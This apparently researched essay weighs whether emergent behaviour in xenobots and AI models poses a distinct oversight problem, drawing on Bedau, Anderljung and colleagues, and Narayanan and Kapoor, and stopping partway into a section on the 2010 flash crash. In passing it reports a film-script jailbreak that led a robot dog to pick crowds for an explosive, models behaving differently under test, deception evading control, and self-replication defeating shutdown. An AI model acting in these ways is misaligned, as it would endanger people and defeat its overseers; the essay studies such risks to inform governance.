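# Does unexpected emergent behaviour in living and artificial systems pose a governance problem for AI safety?

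## What emergent behaviour is, and why makers do not specify everything a system does

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction or training of its parts and that the system's makers did not specify. Living and artificial systems both show it. Xenobots, small self-moving machines that researchers make from cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, have swept loose cells into heaps that became new xenobots, although nobody had designed them to make copies. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer a kind of query they were not trained on when the query comes with a few examples. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) describes this ability as a novel emergent behaviour.

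AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, depends on somebody being able to check what a system will do. People disagree about how far emergent behaviour undermines that check. Some think it creates a problem that older technologies did not, because an inspector can compare a bridge with its drawings, but there are no drawings for behaviour that nobody specified. Others think the problem is familiar, because doctors already prescribe drugs whose full effects nobody can work out from the chemistry, and they rely on trials, monitoring and the option of withdrawing the drug. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because writers use the word "emergent" to mean different things.

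### Weak and strong emergence

The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, finds no consensus on how to define the term. He bases his own definition on novelty, so a property of a whole is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. For example, the shininess of a piece of gold is emergent because a single gold atom is not shiny, but its mass is not emergent because it is the sum of the masses of the atoms. McKenzie also reviews twelve other traits that writers have attached to emergence, including unpredictability, and holds that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for novelty. Calling a behaviour emergent therefore does not imply that nobody could have predicted it.

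Much of the modern discussion goes back to *More Is Different*, by the physicist Anderson (1972). He fully accepted reductionism, the claim that everything obeys the same basic laws, but rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, the claim that a person who knows those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe. He rejected it because large collections of particles have properties that nobody can extrapolate from a few particles. His example was superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before they succeeded.

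*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives an exact definition of weak emergence. The definition applies to a system made of small parts whose states change from one moment to the next according to a fixed rule. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the system's external conditions (its starting state and whatever reaches it from outside) "but only by simulation". To find out whether the property will occur, one has to apply the rule repeatedly and watch, and the effort grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see. Bedau attributes this to the system rather than to human limits, because even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

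His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and time moves in steps. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the step before. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise it survives. Here is what the rule does to one pattern of five living cells (O) over four steps:

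```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. O . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . O .   O . O .   . . O .   . O . .   . . O .
O O O .   . O O .   O . O .   . . O O   . . . O
. . . .   . O . .   . O O .   . O O .   . O O O
```

At step 4 the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. Enthusiasts call this pattern a glider, and on an empty grid it travels diagonally forever. The rule concerns only a single cell and its neighbours, and contains no term for shape or movement.

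Once someone has seen how a glider moves, they can predict without simulation that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal. But they usually need a simulation to find out whether a random scatter of living cells will produce a glider. Bedau shows one scatter in which a glider was forming by step 26 and another that had produced none by step 115. The only known way to tell such cases apart is to run them. The R pentomino, which has five cells like the glider, throws off gliders and debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. No general method can decide which patterns settle, because gliders can serve as the signals in a working computer built inside the grid, and no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

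Still, someone who runs many random starting grids will learn that most of them soon produce gliders, and can measure how often. Bedau writes the result as a law, prob(X is G) = k, where X is a random starting grid, G is the property of quickly producing a glider, and k is the measured frequency. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports something similar for the Game of Life: a model built up from the cell rule mispredicted the overall behaviour, while simple large-scale models did well after being fitted to simulation data. So experience can make emergent behaviour predictable on average, provided that the next case resembles the ones already run, and much of the argument about AI depends on whether it does.

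Strong emergence is a far bolder idea. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Other versions add that the whole has a causal power over its parts that does not come from the parts, which Bedau calls "uncomfortably like magic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes a lack of clear empirical evidence for strong emergence, though it also includes defenders' replies.

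The governance question does not depend on settling that dispute. An AI model's output follows by arithmetic from its stored numbers, its input and any random draws, and the worry about xenobots does not require frog cells to break the laws of chemistry. A regulator who cannot foresee a behaviour faces the same problem whether it is unpredictable in principle or merely too hard to calculate. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that Bedau's notion of emergence captures only a limit on what people can know. That objection matters less here than in metaphysics, because oversight depends on what people can know.

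A more awkward feature of weak emergence is how much it covers. Bedau concedes that even a knife's capacity to slice a loaf may qualify, relative to the knife's molecules, and he describes the phenomenon as "the rule rather than the exception". If so, the label alone cannot tell anybody which systems deserve attention. (AI researchers also use "emergent" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, though *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) cites work that puts much of the apparent suddenness down to the scoring of the tests.)

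### Undesigned, unpredicted and undetected

Someone who calls a behaviour emergent may mean that nobody designed it, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody had noticed it was there. Each of these can be true without the other two.

A behaviour is undesigned if the makers neither specified it nor selected for it, whether or not they foresaw it. Bedau's paper gives a good example from a simulation that the physicist Norman Packard devised. Simple agents move about a grid and gather resources, and their genes determine how they respond to their surroundings. Agents that gather enough reproduce, and their genes mutate when copied. Bedau and a colleague gave every agent an extra gene that set the agent's mutation rate. The program contained no target for that rate, but they reasoned that too little mutation would leave the population stuck in its existing habits, while too much would swamp good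 habits with random ones. They expected mutation rates to move towards the boundary between those conditions, roughly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the rates did. When the researchers scrambled all the agents' behavioural genes at step 333,333, so that the population had to start afresh, the rates rose and later fell back, which also fit the hypothesis. Nobody had designed this behaviour, but the researchers had predicted it and recorded it as it happened.

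A behaviour is unpredicted if the makers did not foresee it before somebody observed it. Suppose a team trains a chess program to win, and the program wins a game with a sacrifice that no one on the team had imagined. The sacrifice is unpredicted, even though the team selected for strong moves and everyone can see the move on the board.

A behaviour is undetected if it is already present in a system and the people responsible for the system have not noticed it. For example, a programmer might hide a back door in a bank's software that bypasses the password check. The programmer designed the back door and knows exactly what it will do, but the bank, which is responsible for the software, does not know it exists.

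These differences affect what would help. If a behaviour is undesigned but foreseen, the makers can plan for it, and it may even be useful. Unpredicted behaviour calls for testing the system under more varied conditions before anyone relies on it, and for keeping a way to stop it. The bank needs somebody to inspect the software it already has, so better forecasting would not help it. A behaviour stops being undetected when somebody responsible notices it, but later discoveries cannot change whether it was predicted.

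Weak emergence fits these categories only loosely. It makes behaviour hard to predict, since somebody has to run the system or a simulation of it, but the mutation rates show that a good hypothesis can sometimes predict the behaviour before the run. It does not affect whether anyone monitors the system.

### Why nobody writes the behaviour down

Chalmers observes that the computations of a program in COBOL, an old business programming language, seem much less emergent than the behaviour of a neural network, the kind of system on which current AI models are built. The COBOL program is complicated because a programmer made it so, piece by piece. In a neural network, as in the Game of Life, complicated behaviour comes from simple elements combining in simple ways. There are several ways makers end up with behaviour they did not specify.

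With living material, the parts organise themselves. Gershenson (2022), in *Emergence in artificial life*, calls a system self-organising when its global patterns result from interactions among its components. A standard computer example is a flock of simulated birds, each following three rules: avoid collisions, match the average velocity of its neighbours, and stay close to them. The flock has no leader, and the program contains no description of a flock. Cells interact in far more complex ways, through chemistry. The builder of a biobot (a small self-moving machine made of living cells) chooses the cells, their arrangement and their surroundings, but does not instruct each cell. Even a full list of the parts would not show how the whole system behaves. McKenzie points out that biologists have had the complete human DNA sequence for more than two decades and still struggle to explain how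 different genes lead to different biological properties.

Evolutionary algorithms leave the design to a search. The engineer writes down a goal and a way to score it, such as the distance a simulated body travels in ten seconds. The computer generates a batch of random designs, scores each one, discards the poor ones, and replaces them with randomly altered copies of the good ones. It repeats this cycle, often for many generations. If a body scores well by toppling over rather than walking, the algorithm keeps it, because the score measures only distance. Gershenson describes xenobots as designed by artificial evolution and built from frog embryonic cells, so both a search and self-organising material contributed to them.

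Developers of AI models use a different kind of search, called training. A language model is a fixed arrangement of calculations containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out at random values. In the first stage of training, the computer feeds the model a stretch of text and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The computer compares this with the word that actually came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly that way. In symbols,

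θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The computer repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later stages, people or automatic checks score whole answers, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody writes a rule such as "when a user asks for a summary, do this". Developers choose the text, the scoring and the examples of good answers, and what they deliberately reward counts as designed. But the scores cover only the cases that came up in training, and many different settings of the weights could do equally well on those cases yet lead to different behaviour in other situations. Developers do not specify which of these settings the model should end up with, and often could not describe the difference. *On the Opportunities and Risks of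 Foundation Models* (2021) describes the behaviour of such systems in this sense as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and as a source of both scientific excitement and anxiety about unanticipated consequences. A developer can print out every weight, just as a player of the Game of Life can read the whole rule, but generally still has to run the model to find out what it will do.

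### Who carries out oversight

Oversight is the review, testing, monitoring and correction of a system by its developer, an outside evaluator or a public authority. Governance is the set of laws, standards, company policies and funding conditions that determine who must do this work, when, and what happens after a bad result. For an AI model, the developer usually tests first and has the most access. Outside evaluators, which may be non-profit groups or government institutes, also run tests, often with less time and access. Public authorities can require information or impose penalties where the law allows. For a biobot, the corresponding bodies are the laboratory, the review committees of its university or company, the funders, and whichever regulator covers the intended use.

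The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Emergent behaviour makes the choice harder when it appears only in a running system, because some of the evidence cannot exist until somebody has built and run the system.

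## The case that emergent behaviour is a distinct problem for oversight

People who see a distinct problem here rarely object to surprise as such. They worry about the gap between the moment a system acquires a behaviour and the moment somebody responsible for the system notices it. Several writers have supplied parts of the argument, and in its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Some systems acquire behaviour that their makers neither specified nor foresaw.
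2. Oversight acts mostly on what somebody has specified in advance, such as an intended use, a named hazard or a foreseeable defect.
3. Such behaviour therefore escapes oversight until somebody sees it.
4. In some systems the first sighting may come too late, because the behaviour has already spread, nobody can reverse it, or the system has been concealing it.
5. Those systems therefore need oversight that does not wait for the first sighting.

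The first premise needs both of its halves, since makers can plan for undesigned behaviour that they foresee.

Suppose a company sells a coffee machine that leaks when filled with very hard water. Nobody specified the leak or thought to test the machine with such water, so it passes inspection. Customers then complain, and the company recalls it. Steps 1 to 3 describe this case, but the harm is minor. It is step 4, which concerns copying, reversal and concealment rather than emergence, that could make such a surprise catastrophic. Someone could therefore accept the first three steps and still think that ordinary product safety is enough.

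### How a model comes to have abilities that nobody listed

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) describes how a language model's overall loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, training data and computing power. Developers can therefore forecast a new model's loss very well, but they cannot tell from the curve which particular tasks the model will be able to do. The paper's clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right.

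The smooth curve and the sudden jump are compatible because the loss is an average over every kind of text. It can be written as

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + f₃L₃ + …,

where each f is the share of the text that belongs to one kind and each L with a number is the model's error on that kind. If sums make up a millionth of the text, a model can go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them, and L will fall by only a millionth of that improvement. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than as an average over a season. They also report that, in their experience, such jumps happen in only a minority of tasks, though they are not especially rare.

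Their own experiment shows a different difficulty. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a person charged with a crime in the United States is to offend again. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and asked the models to make the same prediction. They did not think anyone should use a language model for this, and chose the task because the harm would be obvious. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the description included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although COMPAS wrongly predicted new offences more often for both groups.

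Nobody had trained the models to do this. But accuracy rose with model size, without the sharp jump seen in addition, so the experiment is only weak evidence that abilities appear unpredictably. It is better evidence that a model can have an ability, including a bias, that goes undetected until somebody asks for it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used these observations to argue for new rules. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes, and not all of them endorse every claim. The paper defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It argues that such abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after release, and calls this the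 unexpected capabilities problem.

A model can gain abilities after release even if its developer never changes it again. A customer may train it further on specialised data (fine-tuning). Users also find better ways of asking, and telling some models to reason step by step made them markedly better at solving problems. Others connect the model to a calculator or a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. Unexpected behaviour can also go unnoticed for a long time. Years after GPT-3's release, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

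Critics argue that abilities seem to appear suddenly because tests score answers as right or wrong, and that a finer scale would show steady improvement. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that researchers often cannot tell beforehand which finer scale would have predicted the result. This reply has some force, but it concerns only abilities that grow with model size. The recidivism experiment would support the first premise even if every ability improved smoothly, because researchers cannot track improvement on a task that nobody has thought of.

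### Why tests and rules can miss it

Step 3 does not quite follow from the first two. Oversight could include an open-ended search for what a system can do, and a good search might find behaviour that no one had named. Ganguli and colleagues recommend such searches, including "red teaming", in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model before release.

Such a search may not be enough, according to *AI governance challenges part 1* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, because a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. For example, a single lie in a hundred tests would show that a model can lie, but finding none would show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

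Tests can miss rare behaviour that still affects many users. Suppose a model lies at random in one conversation in 10,000. A hundred test conversations will reveal no lie about 99% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99), but a million users with one conversation each would meet about 100 lies. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days of its release. If a hundred tests find no lies, we can rule out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. Even that assumes that the tests resemble what users will do, and users try things the testers never thought of. CFG adds that the UK's AI Safety Institute declined to designate any system as "safe" on the basis of its tests.

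This is a strong point about proof, but inspectors of other products cannot prove the absence of every defect either. They rely on evidence that a defect is rare, which is enough when a rare failure does limited damage. The argument from the limits of testing therefore also depends on the fourth premise.

Unexpected abilities also make it harder to decide what a rule should cover. Anderljung and colleagues observe that many existing and proposed AI rules apply to the setting in which a model is used, such as policing or critical infrastructure. These rules work when the users who pose a risk are organisations such as hospitals or power companies, but a general-purpose model with an unexpected dangerous ability is also available to people whom no sector regulator watches, including criminals. People can also use a model for things outside its stated purpose. The makers of the video game *AI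 Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, makes the broadest version of this criticism. Regulators who follow a risk-based approach identify possible harms, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and set controls to match. Paz argues that this presumes they can list the harms in advance, but many arise from interactions between models, companies, users and the rules themselves. For example, a company may redesign its product to fall into a lower risk category without reducing the harm. Paz's working paper relies on complex systems theory and does not measure how often this happens. Many of the harms it names, such as discrimination and market distortion, build up over time, so regulators may still be able to correct them.

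Engineers used to be able to map every path that a factory robot's arm could take and put a cage around it. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that no one can do this for a household robot that uses a language model to plan as it goes. He and his colleagues bypassed the safety training of AI-controlled robots by presenting dangerous requests as dialogue for a film script, and in one trial a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive device. They were trying to cause this behaviour, so the trial shows how weak the safeguards were rather than what the robot would do unprompted.

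Assigning a person to check AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, does not guarantee effective oversight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) holds that oversight of these agents is meaningful only if reviewers can see what the system does and have the expertise, authority and practical capacity to act. Reviewers who cannot see what it does may end up completing forms about a system they do not control.

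### When the first sighting comes too late

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after discovering a problem, but once other people have the weights, it cannot switch off their copies. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a language model, on condition that they did not pass it on. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues call this the proliferation problem. The danger comes from combining it with unexpected capabilities, because a developer may not learn that a model needed to be secured until after somebody has published, stolen or reproduced it.

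People copied LLaMA, but an AI system might copy itself, which would be more alarming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes autonomous replication as the ability to make copies, spread them across computers and get around obstacles without human help, and argues that shutting down servers would no longer work against a system that could do this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also connects replication with the loss of shutdown, in a statement reprinted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). It says the risk from AI agents with harmful aims stays limited as long as people can easily catch them and shut them down. This is close to the fourth premise, but it also implies that the premise is false of any system that people can still catch.

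If a model concealed an emergent behaviour, it would take longer for anyone to notice it, even if the model were never copied. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that models sometimes behave differently in testing than in use. They listed evading human control through deception as a dangerous ability, but said it was unclear whether models would develop in that direction.

A system may also change after testing. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers AI agents that alter their own weights, memory or tools while in use, and argues that their goals may drift away from what people intended. The system in use would then differ from the one tested at release.

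For living machines, the argument rests mainly on ones that nobody has built. Coghlan and Leins, two researchers at the University of Melbourne, wrote *Living robots* soon after the first xenobots appeared. They noted that xenobots could not reproduce, and treated biobots that could as a speculative possibility worth thinking about early. If long-lived, self-maintaining or reproducing biobots escaped or were released, they might interfere with the life cycles of natural organisms. By December 2021, Coghlan and Leins (2021) were discussing xenobots that did replicate, for a few generations, in *Will self-replicating 'xenobots' cure diseases, yield new bioweapons*.

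Speculation quickly became fact, which supports the first premise but gives much less support to the fourth. The first xenobots survived for about a week on the energy stored in their cells, and the replicating ones needed a supply of loose frog cells. Coghlan and Leins themselves conclude that current xenobots are not too dangerous to study, though future ones might be. They also worry that somebody could use biobots to carry harmful agents, but that would be deliberate and would not depend on emergent behaviour.

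### Hossaini's biodigital agents

*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025), published in the biology journal *Organisms*, links living and digital systems much more closely. Hossaini is concerned with agency, meaning the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. He thinks biology suggests that agency can come before advanced intelligence, because bacteria, slime moulds and insects were acting to keep themselves alive long before anything could reason. Many warnings about AI instead assume that machines will first become far more intelligent than people and then escape control.

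Hossaini adapts his definition of an autonomous agent from the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Such an agent produces its own components, can reproduce, and captures energy to run its metabolism through at least one work cycle. A work cycle is a process that uses energy to do something and then returns to its starting point, as a piston does. Today's AI systems don't meet this definition because they pursue goals people assign and run on power people supply. A "biodigital agent" would be a machine that meets it. Hossaini thinks engineers could create one, deliberately or by accident, with far less than human intelligence. He thinks it could then spread as zebra mussels do when they reach a new lake.

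He uses examples of simple systems to argue that surprisingly complex behaviour does not require much intelligence. Bees solve counting tasks by flying past objects in a particular pattern, with no concept of number, and digital models of bees can do the same. A crude robot described in 1998 learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and its limited vision and memory helped. These examples support his claim, but they do not show a machine beginning to gather its own energy or build its own replacements, which are the parts of his definition that make an agent dangerous. He concedes that nobody has a framework for judging whether machines could evolve in this way.

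Hossaini proposes three measures, and his premises support them unevenly.

The first is a set of engineering standards that would ban AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment. If capturing energy is a necessary part of agency, the ban would prevent agents in Hossaini's sense. But it would also cover a solar-powered weather station with some AI in it, which cannot reproduce and threatens nobody. It would miss a program that copied itself from server to server, because the program would run on electricity the servers' owners paid for. Hossaini says that viruses, unlike bacteria, are not alive because they cannot process energy for themselves, yet he lists smallpox, a virus, among the invaders that cause widespread harm without intelligence. Something that reproduces using another's energy can evidently be dangerous, so the ban seems to target the wrong part of his definition.

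Hossaini also wants energy audits of digital systems, including a search of the internet for unusual flows of energy and information. He says biodigital agents may already exist there, but that nobody knows. An audit suits something already present but undetected, and it could expose a large amount of unexplained computing. But power use in a data centre rises and falls with ordinary work, so a small program might never stand out. He gives no estimate of how much energy an agent would use or how large a deviation should raise an alarm, so it is impossible to say whether the audit would work.

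His best-supported proposal is containment, which he would borrow from epidemic control. Quickly isolating an infected system makes sense for anything that copies itself, whether or not it is an agent in the biological sense, so the proposal hardly needs his theory of agency. He also says little about how containment would work.

Other biologists have since focused on copying instead of energy. In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says in its account of the paper that such systems may soon emerge. If variants of an AI system copy themselves with small differences, the variants best at getting copied will become more common, whatever anyone intended. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major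 transition in evolution*, proposes controlling replication and changing the selection pressures so that deceptive variants do not outcompete honest ones. These measures would also apply to the program that runs on other people's servers, because they act on replication itself.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of this kind would be a grave threat, but thought the paper exaggerated how near it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is an argument against waiting for certainty, but it does not show how near the danger is, which was the point Boudry disputed. People need some idea of that to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

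### Whether the argument condemns every complex technology

An obvious objection is that this argument would require special oversight of almost everything. Aircraft, power grids and new drugs have all behaved in ways that nobody specified, and no test can prove that any of them is free of hidden faults.

Defenders can answer that the first three steps do apply to almost everything, and that the fourth picks out a much smaller class. What matters is how many people or places a single fault can reach, whether the thing can multiply, and whether anybody can undo what has happened:

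| System | Can it multiply outside its maker's control? | Can the maker stop it after a bad discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine that leaks | No | Yes, by a recall |
| Drug with an unforeseen side effect | No | Mostly: the maker can withdraw it, though some patients may not recover |
| AI model on its developer's own servers | Only if the weights get out | Yes, by switching it off |
| AI model with published weights | Yes, anyone can copy it | No |
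| Present-day xenobot | No, it needs a supply of loose frog cells | Yes, it soon dies |
| Long-lived, reproducing biobot (hypothetical) | Yes | Perhaps not after release |

Anderljung and colleagues propose a similar limit. They want to regulate only the development of models that could do such serious harm that remedies after the fact would be insufficient. They exclude narrow models, such as one built to find toxic molecules, even if these are dangerous, because their makers intend or at least foresee the harm and more targeted laws can deal with it. They also suggest exempting every model trained with less than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level they expected to cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. Most AI developers would never come near it. They admit that this threshold is rough, since better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing,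 so a fixed threshold will exempt more capable models each year.

The reply narrows the argument, but it also weakens the claim that the problem is new, because governments have long dealt with invasive species and infectious diseases, which also multiply and are hard to reverse. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) goes further, arguing that AI will pose challenges unlike those of any earlier high-risk technology because a selfish agent more intelligent than people could use its intelligence to resist containment. That claim needs much stronger assumptions about future AI than the table does. Without them, emergent behaviour in the narrower class is a different problem from a faulty product but similar to a new pathogen.

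Somebody also has to decide which systems count as evolvable AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept that evolvable AI deserves separate treatment but argue that regulators cannot act on the idea until someone defines how to measure it. Müller and his colleagues distinguish "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh want a repeatable test for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls, and would assess both the model and the whole arrangement of agents around it.

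The table also shows that a model's place in the class depends partly on its developer. A company can recover a model if the weights are only on its own servers, but not once they are on a public website. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the technical and legal ability to withdraw a model at short notice, and that they hold back its weights until publishing them appears sufficiently safe.

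## The case that emergent behaviour is familiar and manageable

People who doubt that emergent behaviour needs a special kind of oversight make three separate claims, and often run them together:

- Society already governs many technologies that behave in ways nobody specified.
- Much of what AI researchers call emergence is something more ordinary, such as learning.
- People can limit harm without predicting each behaviour that might cause it.

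Policy depends mostly on the claim about limiting harm, and the other two claims do not establish it. People can manage a familiar danger badly, as when Americans travelled by steamboat for decades while the boilers kept exploding. Naming a harmful behaviour correctly does not reduce the damage it does.

### Technologies that society already governs

Drivers who each keep what they think is a safe distance can produce a traffic jam on a road with nothing blocking it. Electricity grids and stock markets also behave in ways that no participant chose, and governments regulate all three without a theory of emergence. One would expect this if weak emergence is as common as Bedau thinks.

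The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor a technical breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor.

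Some who argue that emergent behaviour is manageable expect the effects of AI to arrive over decades. A laboratory may improve a method overnight, but companies still have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work to use those products well. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before they showed up clearly in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. The need for safety slows development further. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of trial and improvement, because they could not safely learn from millions of crashes.

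This slowness gives people time to notice problems with emergent behaviour while little depends on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system would have to do well at many such errands before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

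One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows a weakness in this argument. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complicated models spread slowly in safety-critical work. But hospitals had adopted this one before anyone found the fault, so its first real-world test was on a high-stakes task.

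The argument also assumes that a system will behave in important work much as it did in unimportant work. A model that behaved well only until it gained power would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. These are advantages, but how much they help depends on research that was still under way at the time.

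### What the word "emergence" should mean

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". Some researchers use it for an ability that improves suddenly as models grow, some for any ability that developers did not train for, and others for an internal "world model" that a network builds while it learns to predict text. According to Krakauer and colleagues, most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) equate emergence with sudden appearance. Krakauer and colleagues think neither surprise nor suddenness is enough to make an ability emergent.

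Their own requirement for emergence is that the system has a new organisation that allows a shorter description which still predicts what the system will do. A physicist could in principle describe water in a pipe by listing the position and momentum of every molecule. With fluid dynamics, the physicist can ignore the molecules and use only a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. To show that an ability is emergent in a language model, researchers would have to find a comparable structure inside the network and show that it produces the ability.

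Krakauer and colleagues' closest example to this in a language model is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a compact representation of the board inside it, although nobody had shown it a board. But another study concluded that this was a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves is weak.

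Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of complicated behaviour. In physics, it arises from many simple parts following simple rules. Brains, economies and language models get much of their complexity from a complicated environment. If a model learned arithmetic from an enormous amount of text, training may in effect have programmed it to add, and they would hardly call that emergence. A sudden improvement would not change their minds, because an ordinary program may also do nothing useful until someone adds the last piece.

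This is a good argument for using the word more carefully, but it does not make oversight easier. A model that learned addition from its training text still has an ability that its developers did not choose and may not have predicted or noticed.

Emergence may even make a system easier to oversee. Weak emergence in Bedau's sense makes behaviour hard to predict, but Krakauer and colleagues call a behaviour emergent only when a simpler description lets people predict it. The glider in the Game of Life fits both accounts. For Krakauer and colleagues, the simpler description gives an overseer "levers for control and design". They also quote researchers at Anthropic who found that even a simple response from a model seemed to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe it. If so, the model's behaviour may not be emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, which would leave its overseers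 without a simpler description, like fluid dynamics, to rely on.

### Limiting harm without predicting it

Paz argued that regulators cannot list the harms of AI in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they conclude that governments should prepare for harm in general, so that whatever goes wrong does less damage. They call this resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm.

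Many of the tools come from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning machine into a safe state. A circuit breaker stops operations when a measurement passes a limit. The principle of "least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires, so an AI agent with access to a calendar but not a bank account cannot empty the account, even if it behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor add early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. None of these measures requires predicting which behaviour will appear.

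Anderljung and colleagues advise holding back the weights of possibly dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, generally favour wide access, because defenders can then use powerful models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and because a single flaw does more damage when everyone depends on the same few models. They admit that open release would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed, so the two sides disagree partly because they fear different things.

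In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who argues that emergent capabilities make AI fundamentally different from earlier technologies and so justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. They set out the drawbacks of such measures, propose ways to improve resilience without them, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a difficulty for their position, because resilience measures protect nobody until they are funded.

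### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" as a case where regulators responded to a new danger from automation as it arose. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down because of the Greek debt crisis, fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

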